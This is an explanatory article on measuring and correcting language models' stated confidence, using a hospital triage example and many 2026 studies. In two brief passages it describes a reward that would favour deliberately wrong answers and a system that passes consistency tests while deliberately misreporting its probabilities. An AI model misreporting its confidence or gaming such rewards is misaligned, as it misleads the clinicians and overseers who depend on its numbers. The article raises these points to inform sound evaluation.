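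Counting yes-or-no answers can fail completely as a way to estimate risk. A model that correctly puts a patient's risk of deteriorating at 10% should answer "no" every time it is asked whether he will deteriorate, so ten samples would suggest a risk of zero. Asking for a probability each time and averaging the replies is better. For diagnoses, the hospital can look up past cases in which seven of ten answers agreed. If the majority answer was right in 55% of them, 55% is a better estimate of the probability that the diagnosis is correct than 70%.

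### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. To train it, researchers need questions with known answers, the model's answers to them, and the activations it produced while answering. Outsiders can rarely use this method on a closed commercial model because they rarely have access to its activations.

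Probes can find information missing from a model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, so their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Probes on the same questions scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92 on the misconceptions that semantic entropy failed to detect.

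It is less clear what the probes detect. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations before it began to answer a question, to predict whether its ten answers would disagree. They tested 24 combinations of model and question set, each at the earliest layer where the probe worked. In 12 of the 24, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall, the probe was no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. Such a probe may have learned only which kinds of question tend to be hard. It could then miss an unusual patient whose notes resemble those of an easy case. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions also work for agents' actions.

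### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a model trained this way to be overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model report a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

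reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best probability to report is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that answer's true probability of being right.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0, so the reward would favour wrong answers when the model is unsure.

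The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with the ordinary reward and 3 with the Brier penalty, which hardly changed accuracy (62% against 63%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 46 points with the ordinary reward and 21 with the Brier penalty. Between the familiar and unfamiliar questions, the gap rose from 7 points to 24 for a separate language model trained only to judge the answers, and from 10 to 38 for a probe. Token probabilities had a large gap on both (36 and 42 points), since the model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it out.

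Training on real events is closer to what the hospital needs. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about such events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4%. The model saw only news from before a cut-off date, and the researchers scored its forecasts against what later happened. They compared five proper scoring rules, which all reward the true probability most but penalise errors differently. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and the trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Always forecasting the average frequency would have scored 0.204.

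Calibration differed more between rules. The average calibration gap was 11 points before training and about 4 after training with the logarithmic rule. That rule is safe here because the model does not choose which event to forecast. A rule that gives most weight to probabilities near 50% left the gap at almost 10 points. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences mean little, but a hospital with a 5% threshold would have reason to avoid a rule that gives little weight to low probabilities.

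### Comparing the methods

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of the methods on 842 questions, after adjusting each method's scores using other questions with known answers. Agreement among ten samples had the best Brier score (0.147), followed by probes (0.152) and stated confidence (0.171). Giving every answer a 28% chance of being right, which was the average, would have scored 0.202. Stated confidence looked the best calibrated, but mainly because its adjusted scores stayed close to 28%. Agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took about ten times as much computation.

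In medicine the results are less consistent. Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods on 583 cases with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, and no type of method was consistently best. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on synthetic cases and real consultations, but it did poorly on cases from licensing exams, where agreement did best. One token-based measure scored 0.77 on the exam cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on the synthetic ones.

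The MedConf paper also argues that confidence in a diagnosis should depend on whether the doctor has enough information. Its own method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms that a diagnosis should cause and has the model mark each one as present, missing or contradicted before it states a confidence. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, MedConf gave appendicitis a confidence of only 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms were missing.

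Some of the conflict between studies may come from how researchers measure confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set that Kim and Kang tested, whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better depended on the prompt used when reading the token probabilities. Most of the models in these comparisons are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. A hospital would learn more from trying two or three methods on its own past cases, with the exact prompt it intends to use, than from these studies.

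### Whether the number matches the model's decisions

A model can state a risk of 10% and still make recommendations as though the risk were 50%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. They then applied two tests that don't require knowing how the model weighs the two kinds of mistake.

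One test is whether the model's decision helps predict the outcome once the stated probability is known. For example, a model might give 100 patients a 10% risk of deteriorating, admit 50 and send the other 50 home. If 8 of the admitted patients deteriorate and only 2 of the others do, the 10% was right on average, but the decisions separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Something in the patients' records influenced the decisions without affecting the stated probability.

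Random probabilities paired with random decisions would pass that test, so the researchers also checked whether, as a model's stated probability of the condition rose, it more often chose the actions that are better for patients who have it. The choices may be partly random, but the trend should not reverse. Because the models could also defer, the researchers counted a violation only if no way of valuing the three actions would make the trend hold.

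The information test covered the four models and four diagnostic tasks that also appear in the revealed-preference study: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases of each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both settings of GPT-5. Choices shifted steadily with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. Another 6 showed no clear trend in either direction, and the trend reversed for Llama on fever.

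Yamin and colleagues proved that the two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes without assumptions about the model's costs. A model that met both might still not use the stated probability internally, and a sufficiently sophisticated system could meet them while deliberately misreporting.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for consistency across many more questions. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three questions asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions included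 a rule, stated as a probability threshold, as how bad each error is, or as a bet. For example, a model should make the same choice whether it is told to act above a 33% probability, told that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 2 or loses 1.

The researchers assumed that all 16 answers about a case reflected a single number, which they call the model's belief, with some random variation. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve the results.

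For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking once captures most of what can be inferred about the model's belief. Wording mattered more for weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

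The probability a model gives can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability from a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one behind the recommendation the doctor sees. This is another reason for a hospital to apply the threshold itself, using an average of several stated probabilities.

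A model can be perfectly consistent and still give wrong probabilities. If a model halved every risk, stating 4% for patients whose true risk is 8%, and based all its decisions on the halved figures, it would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, and a single belief would predict its answers well. But with a 5% threshold, it would send home every patient whose true risk was between 5% and 10%. The hospital could discover the error only by comparing the stated probabilities with patients' outcomes.

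## Checking and correcting the stated confidence

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated probabilities with its results in research mathematics. The dataset is small enough to work through by hand. In August 2026 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers had every solution checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

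Eight of the conjectures already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and five others had faulty or unclear statements. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%. It solved 9, or 10.3%.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram groups cases into bins by their stated probability. For each bin, it plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases where the event happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins, and all five points were below the diagonal.

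| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Expected minus solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 20.05 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 9.31 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 0.90 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

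ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin × |average stated probability − share of events|)

In the lowest bin, the model's probabilities imply 42 × 0.525 = 22.05 solutions. The model found 2, so it overestimated by 20.05. The five overestimates add up to 44.66, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The stated probabilities were about 51 percentage points too high on average.

The choice of bins can change the ECE a great deal. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a 60% risk and 80 of them deteriorate, then gives another 100 an 80% risk and 60 of them deteriorate. With one bin for all 200, the average stated risk and the share who deteriorate are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each stated risk, it is 0.20. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that averaging within bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise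 it. For one image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Finer bins have the opposite problem, because when each holds few cases, chance alone can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 10 patients a 50% risk, the share who deteriorate will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. With 100 patients, the average difference is 4 points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias fades only when the cases greatly outnumber the bins. The number of bins can also change how a diagram looks. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

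For the conjectures, the choice of bins hardly affects the ECE. It is 0.513 whenever the model overestimates the success rate in every bin, including when a single bin holds all 87 problems. The small sample does not explain the gap between stated confidence and the success rate, since the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5 to 18.5%. However, the top bin is useless because it holds only one problem.

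A low ECE does not prove discrimination, since a model that gave every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have had an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The example of a 30% risk in the last section is one case of a general result. If an event's true probability is p and the system reports q, the expected score is

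p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q = p, so an honest report always has the lowest expected score. Some reasonable-looking measures lack this property. If a hospital scored its system by the absolute difference instead of the squared one, a patient with a 10% risk would give an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8q. That score is lowest when q = 0, so the hospital would be rewarding the system for reporting no risk.

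The same algebra splits the score into parts. Within a bin, let p be the share of events and q the stated probability. The (q − p)² terms, averaged over all cases, measure miscalibration. The p(1 − p) terms measure the uncertainty that remains inside the bins, which is lower when the bins separate likely events from unlikely ones. This gives

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

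Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's share of events and the overall share. Base uncertainty is the overall share times one minus that share. For the conjectures, the five bins give 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. The actual score was 0.351, and the difference comes from variation in the stated probabilities within each bin.

Base uncertainty is also the score for stating the overall success rate every time. Someone who knew nothing about geometric analysis but gave every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have scored 0.093, about a quarter of the model's score. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the model. The resolution of 0.010 is small, and chance alone would produce about 0.004 of it with five bins and so few successes.

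A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the base uncertainty. In the hospital example, a system that gives all 1,000 patients a 10% risk scores 0.090, which looks excellent next to 0.351 but requires no knowledge of any individual patient. The calibrated system that sorts them into three risk bands scores 0.069. At the cautious adviser's costs, this small difference was enough to cut the total from 900 units to 560. The score also penalizes an error near the hospital's 5% threshold as much as an equal error far from it, although only the first is likely to change a decision.

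### Ranking

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. The scores between 0.5 and 1 for probes and semantic entropy in the last section are AUROCs. The 9 solved conjectures and 78 unsolved ones form 702 solved-unsolved pairs. With ties counted as half, the model gave the solved conjecture the higher probability in about 501 of them, so its AUROC was 0.714.

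This is useful to a mathematician who has time for only some of the problems. The model gave 17 of them a probability of 75% or more and solved 4 of those, while 17 problems picked at random would have included 1.8 solved ones on average. She should not trust the stated probabilities, but she could sensibly start with those 17 problems.

It is less clear how much to trust this ranking. One argument settled two closely related conjectures and another settled three, so the 9 successes came from only six groups of problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, using 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random ranking. They also did not report how the model's effort was divided among the problems. If it spent more effort on the problems it rated highly, its ratings would look more accurate than they were.

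AUROC doesn't measure the size of the probabilities. Dividing every stated probability by six would lower the average from 61.7% to 10.3% but leave AUROC at 0.714. AUROC also depends on which cases are in the test. The hospital's three-band system has an AUROC of 0.82. If the hospital added 1,000 visibly healthy people, none of whom deteriorated, and the system gave them all a lower risk than anyone else, the AUROC would rise to 0.92, even though the system would be no better at ranking the original patients by risk.

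### How well calibrated current models are

Most tests give less extreme results than the conjectures. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 families on 200 private questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were about facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest tested spatial reasoning, precise calculation and the exact wording of well-known texts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

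The two leaders, Gemini and Claude, reached the same score in different ways. Gemini was right on 83% of the questions, so stating 83% confidence every time would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence scored 28% better than that. Claude was right on 76%, and its stated confidence scored 44% better than a constant 76% would have. The volunteer was right on 70.5% and scored about 50% better by the same calculation, so the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of the three relative to accuracy.

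The benchmark's baseline is random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. Five models scored worse, but this does not always mean that a model's stated confidence was poor. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191 and answered 67% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 67% confidence in every answer, it would have scored a worse 0.220.

Searching through documents is closer to what many organisations want from AI agents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% were right. Scores this close together barely help a reader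 pick out the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores varied more.

When other documents surrounded the relevant ones, 72% of the six models' answers that were graded wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. Some of these answers were correct, but the automatic grader rejected them because they were in unexpected formats. A provisional regrading lowered the figure to about 50%.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) first asked models for their chance of completing a computer task, then let them try it 32 times. It compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. On the easier set, even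 GLM-5.2 had a slightly worse Brier score (0.21) than it would have had by always predicting its average success rate of 73%.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell real portraits from generated ones, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether a text contained made-up claims. The table gives average confidence minus the share of successes. The document-search figures cover only answers with a confidence of 90 or more.

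| Task | Model | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 51 |
| Completing computer tasks (easier set) | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 |
| | Tmax-9B | 22 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 13 |
| Searching a crowded folder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 5 |
| Detecting made-up claims | GPT-6 Luna | 18 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 16 |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
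| | Claude Fable 5 | −6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits and clearly overconfident on documents. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* likewise found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also varies. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models had to guess which text a teenager had written, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relationship with whether it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model's good result on another dataset will hold for its own patients.

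Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Their stated confidence may not err in the same direction as that of earlier models. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are* (2026), Variengien found that recent models underestimated their general abilities, though judging general ability is different from judging whether a particular answer is right.

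Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in developers' public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although every report gave results on many benchmarks. The omission is hard to excuse because most of those benchmarks already record whether each answer was right, so developers would only need to add a confidence score.

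### Correcting the numbers

If a system's errors follow a pattern, its user can learn a rule from past cases for converting each stated probability into a more accurate one. This is called recalibration.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities. The usual choice, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), is the T that makes the known outcomes most probable. With two possible outcomes, dividing by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 97.3% is odds of about 36 to 1, which a temperature of 2 reduces to 6 to 1, or 86%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest method and often the most effective for the classifiers of the time.

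*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applied temperature scaling to 554 choices that GPT-4.1 made in an image task. The model's token probabilities averaged 97.3%, but only 53.4% of its choices were right. A temperature of 16.5 lowered the average to 53.1% and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The Brier score fell from 0.439 to 0.271, still worse than the 0.249 that a constant confidence of 53.4% would have scored. The AUROC hardly changed (0.64 before and 0.62 after), so the corrected probabilities were no better at separating right choices from wrong ones. Asking the model for its confidence did at least as well as the correction. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer code, where recalibration greatly reduced Brier scores but left them barely better than stating the average success rate.

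Temperature scaling could not correct the conjecture forecasts. With two outcomes, it can move a probability towards or away from 50% but not across it. All the stated probabilities were at least 50%, so the best it could do was set them all to 50%.

Platt scaling can move them further because it has two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of stated probability

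Changing a shifts all the forecasts up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Fitting both to the five bins of conjectures gives a = −3.14 and b = 1.46. A stated confidence of 72.4% has log-odds of 0.964, so the corrected log-odds are −3.14 + 1.46 × 0.964 = −1.73, which is a probability of 15%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never receive a lower corrected one. It starts from the share of events that occurred at each stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are out of order. The share of conjectures solved rises from 4.8% to 5.3%, 17.6% and 37.5%, then drops to zero for the single problem in the top bin. Merging the last two bins gives 3 solved out of 9, or 33%. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the same procedure for drawing reliability diagrams because it chooses the bins automatically.

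| Stated | Share solved | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 4.8% | 5% | 5% |
| 62.1% | 5.3% | 8% | 5% |
| 72.4% | 17.6% | 15% | 18% |
| 82.5% | 37.5% | 29% | 33% |
| 90.0% | 0% | 52% | 33% |

Replacing the stated probabilities with these figures would reduce the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.087 with Platt scaling and 0.084 with isotonic regression. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the average forecast, since forecasting 10.3% for every problem scores 0.093. Both corrected scores are also optimistic, because the same 87 problems were used to fit and test the corrections. Even if the problems were unrelated, the 95% interval for b would be roughly 0.2 to 2.7, so the corrected forecasts could easily do worse than a constant forecast on the next 87 conjectures. The two methods differ most at a stated 90%, where the only evidence is one failure.

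### How many labelled cases a correction needs

Kumar and colleagues showed that the number of cases needed for methods such as Platt scaling grows with 1/ε², where ε is the calibration error the user will tolerate, so halving that error requires four times as many cases. Grouping the stated probabilities into bins and replacing each with the share of cases in its bin where the event occurred multiplies the number needed by roughly the number of bins. Isotonic regression also needs many cases. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, as copied on GitVerse, advises against it with far fewer than 1,000 cases, because it then tends to fit random noise in the data.

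When events are rare, the precision of an estimated rate depends more on the number of events than on the number of cases. In the hospital's low-risk band, 20 of 740 patients deteriorate, which is 2.7%. The 95% interval is about 1.8 to 4.1%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the band's true rate is below its 5% threshold. With only a tenth of the data, 2 deteriorations among 74 patients, the interval would be 0.7 to 9.3%, and the hospital could not tell from it whether to send these patients home. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found in simulations that even 100 events are often too few to estimate precisely whether a model's predictions are too high or too low overall. The hospital has 100 events among its 1,000 patients. To check that the correction worked, it would also need further cases that were not used to fit it.

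A hospital with little data would do better to adjust only the overall level, by fitting *a* and leaving *b* at 1, than to fit a flexible curve.

### Calibration within groups

A system can be calibrated overall but wrong about every group of patients. Suppose 140 of the 740 low-risk patients are over 80, and 12 of them deteriorate, along with 8 of the 600 younger ones. The system gives all 740 a risk of 2.7%, which is right on average. But the older patients' risk is 8.6% and the younger ones' is 1.3%, so at a 5% threshold the hospital sends home 140 people it should admit. No correction based on the stated probability alone can fix this, because that probability is the same for both groups.

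Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to predictions of whether an answer contains made-up claims. The paper groups answers by features such as the question's topic, so that a doctor could trust the average prediction for medical questions in particular. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the ECE of the worst group, so that good calibration in a large group doesn't mask bad calibration in a small one.

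A language model's calibration can vary by language and by type of claim. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a model's final layer gave its best-calibrated confidence in English, but an earlier layer was better for nearly all other languages. A developer who checked only English would miss this. In the study of made-up claims, GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 points on average but by 31 on one type of claim, where it was right less than half the time even at stated confidences of up to 95%.

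The hospital can fit a separate correction for patients over 80 if it has enough of them. With 12 deteriorations among 140 patients, the 95% interval for their risk runs from just under 5% to about 14%, so these cases alone do not quite show that the group's risk is above the threshold. Splitting them again by sex and illness would leave groups too small to measure. Somebody therefore has to choose the groups in advance, preferably those where doctors already suspect a difference or where a mistake would be most serious. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for badly calibrated groups that nobody has listed, but any group found by searching needs to be confirmed on new cases.

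### When the cases change

A correction describes how one system's stated confidence related to outcomes in one set of cases. Suppose the hospital fitted its correction when 10% of patients deteriorated, and a flu outbreak raises this to 20%. If the patients who deteriorate look the same as before, and so do those who stay well, every patient's odds of deteriorating are now (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25 times higher. A patient with a corrected risk of 4% now has a risk of 8.6%. The hospital would send him home even though his risk is above its threshold for admission.

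Once the hospital knew the new rate, it could correct this error by multiplying the odds by 2.25. That correction would not be enough if the illness itself looked different, for example because flu patients deteriorate without the warning signs that the system relies on. The hospital would then need new cases to find out what actual risk a stated 4% corresponds to. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to expect some miscalibration whenever they test a model on new patients, and to expect more when those patients, or the ways of measuring them, differ more from the original ones.

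Training a model to state better confidence does not avoid the problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained 10 open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer, so a model would still assign high confidence to a mistake it made every time.

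A new version of the system can invalidate a correction even if the patients stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. If a hospital had been lowering an older model's probabilities and kept doing so after switching to this one, it would make the new model's probabilities less accurate. The hospital should refit the correction whenever the model or the prompt changes, and between changes it should keep comparing recent predictions with patients' outcomes.

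## Judging predictions by the decisions they lead to

A wrong probability raises the hospital's total cost only if it moves a patient across the 5% threshold for admission. Suppose an update to the AI system leaves the three risk bands as they were but raises the middle band's stated risk from 23.6% to 50%. This is a large error, but the hospital was already admitting those 212 patients, so its total cost stays at 560 units. Suppose a different update sets the middle band's stated risk to 3% and the low band's to 1%. The hospital then admits only the high band, and its total cost rises to 1,348 units, the same as with a 50% threshold and more than the 900 units for admitting everyone.

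| Stated risk (low, middle, high band) | ECE | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, 23.6%, 62.5% (calibrated) | 0 | 0.069 | 560 |
| 2.7%, 50%, 62.5% (harmless update) | 0.056 | 0.084 | 560 |
| 1%, 3%, 62.5% (harmful update) | 0.056 | 0.078 | 1,348 |
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 900 |

The hospital could not detect the harmful update using the measures from the last section. Both updates have the same ECE, and AUROC stays at 0.82 because neither changes the ranking of patients. The harmful update has a better Brier score than the harmless one. It also has a better Brier score than predicting 10% for every patient, even though that would cost the hospital 448 units less.

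### Net benefit and the decision curve

Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure that takes the threshold into account, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability. TP is the number of flagged patients who have the event (true positives), and FP is the number of flagged patients who do not (false positives). The odds t/(1 − t) are the weight given to each false positive relative to a true positive. At a 5% threshold the odds are 1/19, so 19 needless admissions cancel out one correct one.

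The calibrated system flags 260 patients, of whom 80 deteriorate, so its net benefit is 80/1,000 − 180/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.0705. Admitting everyone gives 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.0526. The difference of 0.0179 is equivalent to catching 17.9 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. At 19 units each, that equals the 340 units the hospital saves by using the system (900 − 560).

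When the usual practice is to treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as needless interventions avoided. For the hospital this is also 340, since a needless admission counts as a loss of 1 unit. The system actually avoids 720 needless admissions, but the harm from the 20 deteriorations it misses offsets 380 of them.

People disagree about which threshold to use, so a decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, t. Changing the threshold changes both which patients the system flags and how much each false positive counts. The plot includes two baselines, acting on all patients and acting on none, which always has a net benefit of zero.

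| Threshold | Calibrated system | Harmful update | Act on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.026 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.500 |

The best option at each threshold is the one that is highest on the curve. The calibrated system beats both baselines at every threshold from 2.7% to 62.5%, so the two advisers, whose thresholds are 5% and 17%, should both use it. The harmful update is worse than admitting everyone at 5% but better than both baselines at 10%.

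*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) explains where such a change happens. A system beats acting on everyone only if the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold, and it beats acting on no one only if the rate among those it flags is above the threshold. After the harmful update, 70 of the 952 unflagged patients deteriorate, or 7.4%. A hospital with a 5% threshold should not send such a group home, but one with a 10% threshold could. This check requires only a few counts, though a system can pass it and still make avoidable mistakes.

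Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated large groups of patients and distorted their predicted risks without changing the ranking. Every kind of distortion lowered net benefit. But a distorted model did worse than a baseline only when it understated risk at thresholds below the overall event rate or overstated risk at thresholds above it. The hospital is in the first situation, with a threshold of 5% and an event rate of 10%. Predictions that were too close to the average were never worse than both treating all and treating none.

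The same thing happens with real models. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to be benign. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 patients in Norway to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its AUROC there was a respectable 0.77, but it was worse than a baseline at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it on the Indiana patients removed the problem, at least for those same patients.

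A model that ranks patients better than another can still lead to poor decisions. A later paper also called *Decision curve analysis* compares two models of prostate cancer risk, Sunnybrook (AUROC 0.67) and PCPT (0.61). Sunnybrook ranked men better, but it understated their risk, and at some low thresholds doctors would have done better to biopsy everyone than to rely on it.

### Misreading the curve

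*Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation*, a tutorial for researchers, mistakenly suggests treating the threshold where net benefit peaks as the best one for making decisions. The calibrated hospital system's net benefit is highest, at 0.10, when the threshold is zero, because false positives then carry no weight. A hospital that followed the tutorial would therefore use a threshold of zero and admit everyone.

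Vickers and colleagues describe a similar error, in which researchers find that a model does best at thresholds of 30 to 40% and conclude that patients should be treated once their risk reaches that range. They should instead use the harms of each mistake to work out which thresholds are reasonable, and then check whether the model does best across that range. If the best option changes within the range, the usual conclusion is that the model's benefit is unproven. For the hospital, a range of 5 to 17% would cover both advisers' thresholds, and the harmful update fails at the lower end.

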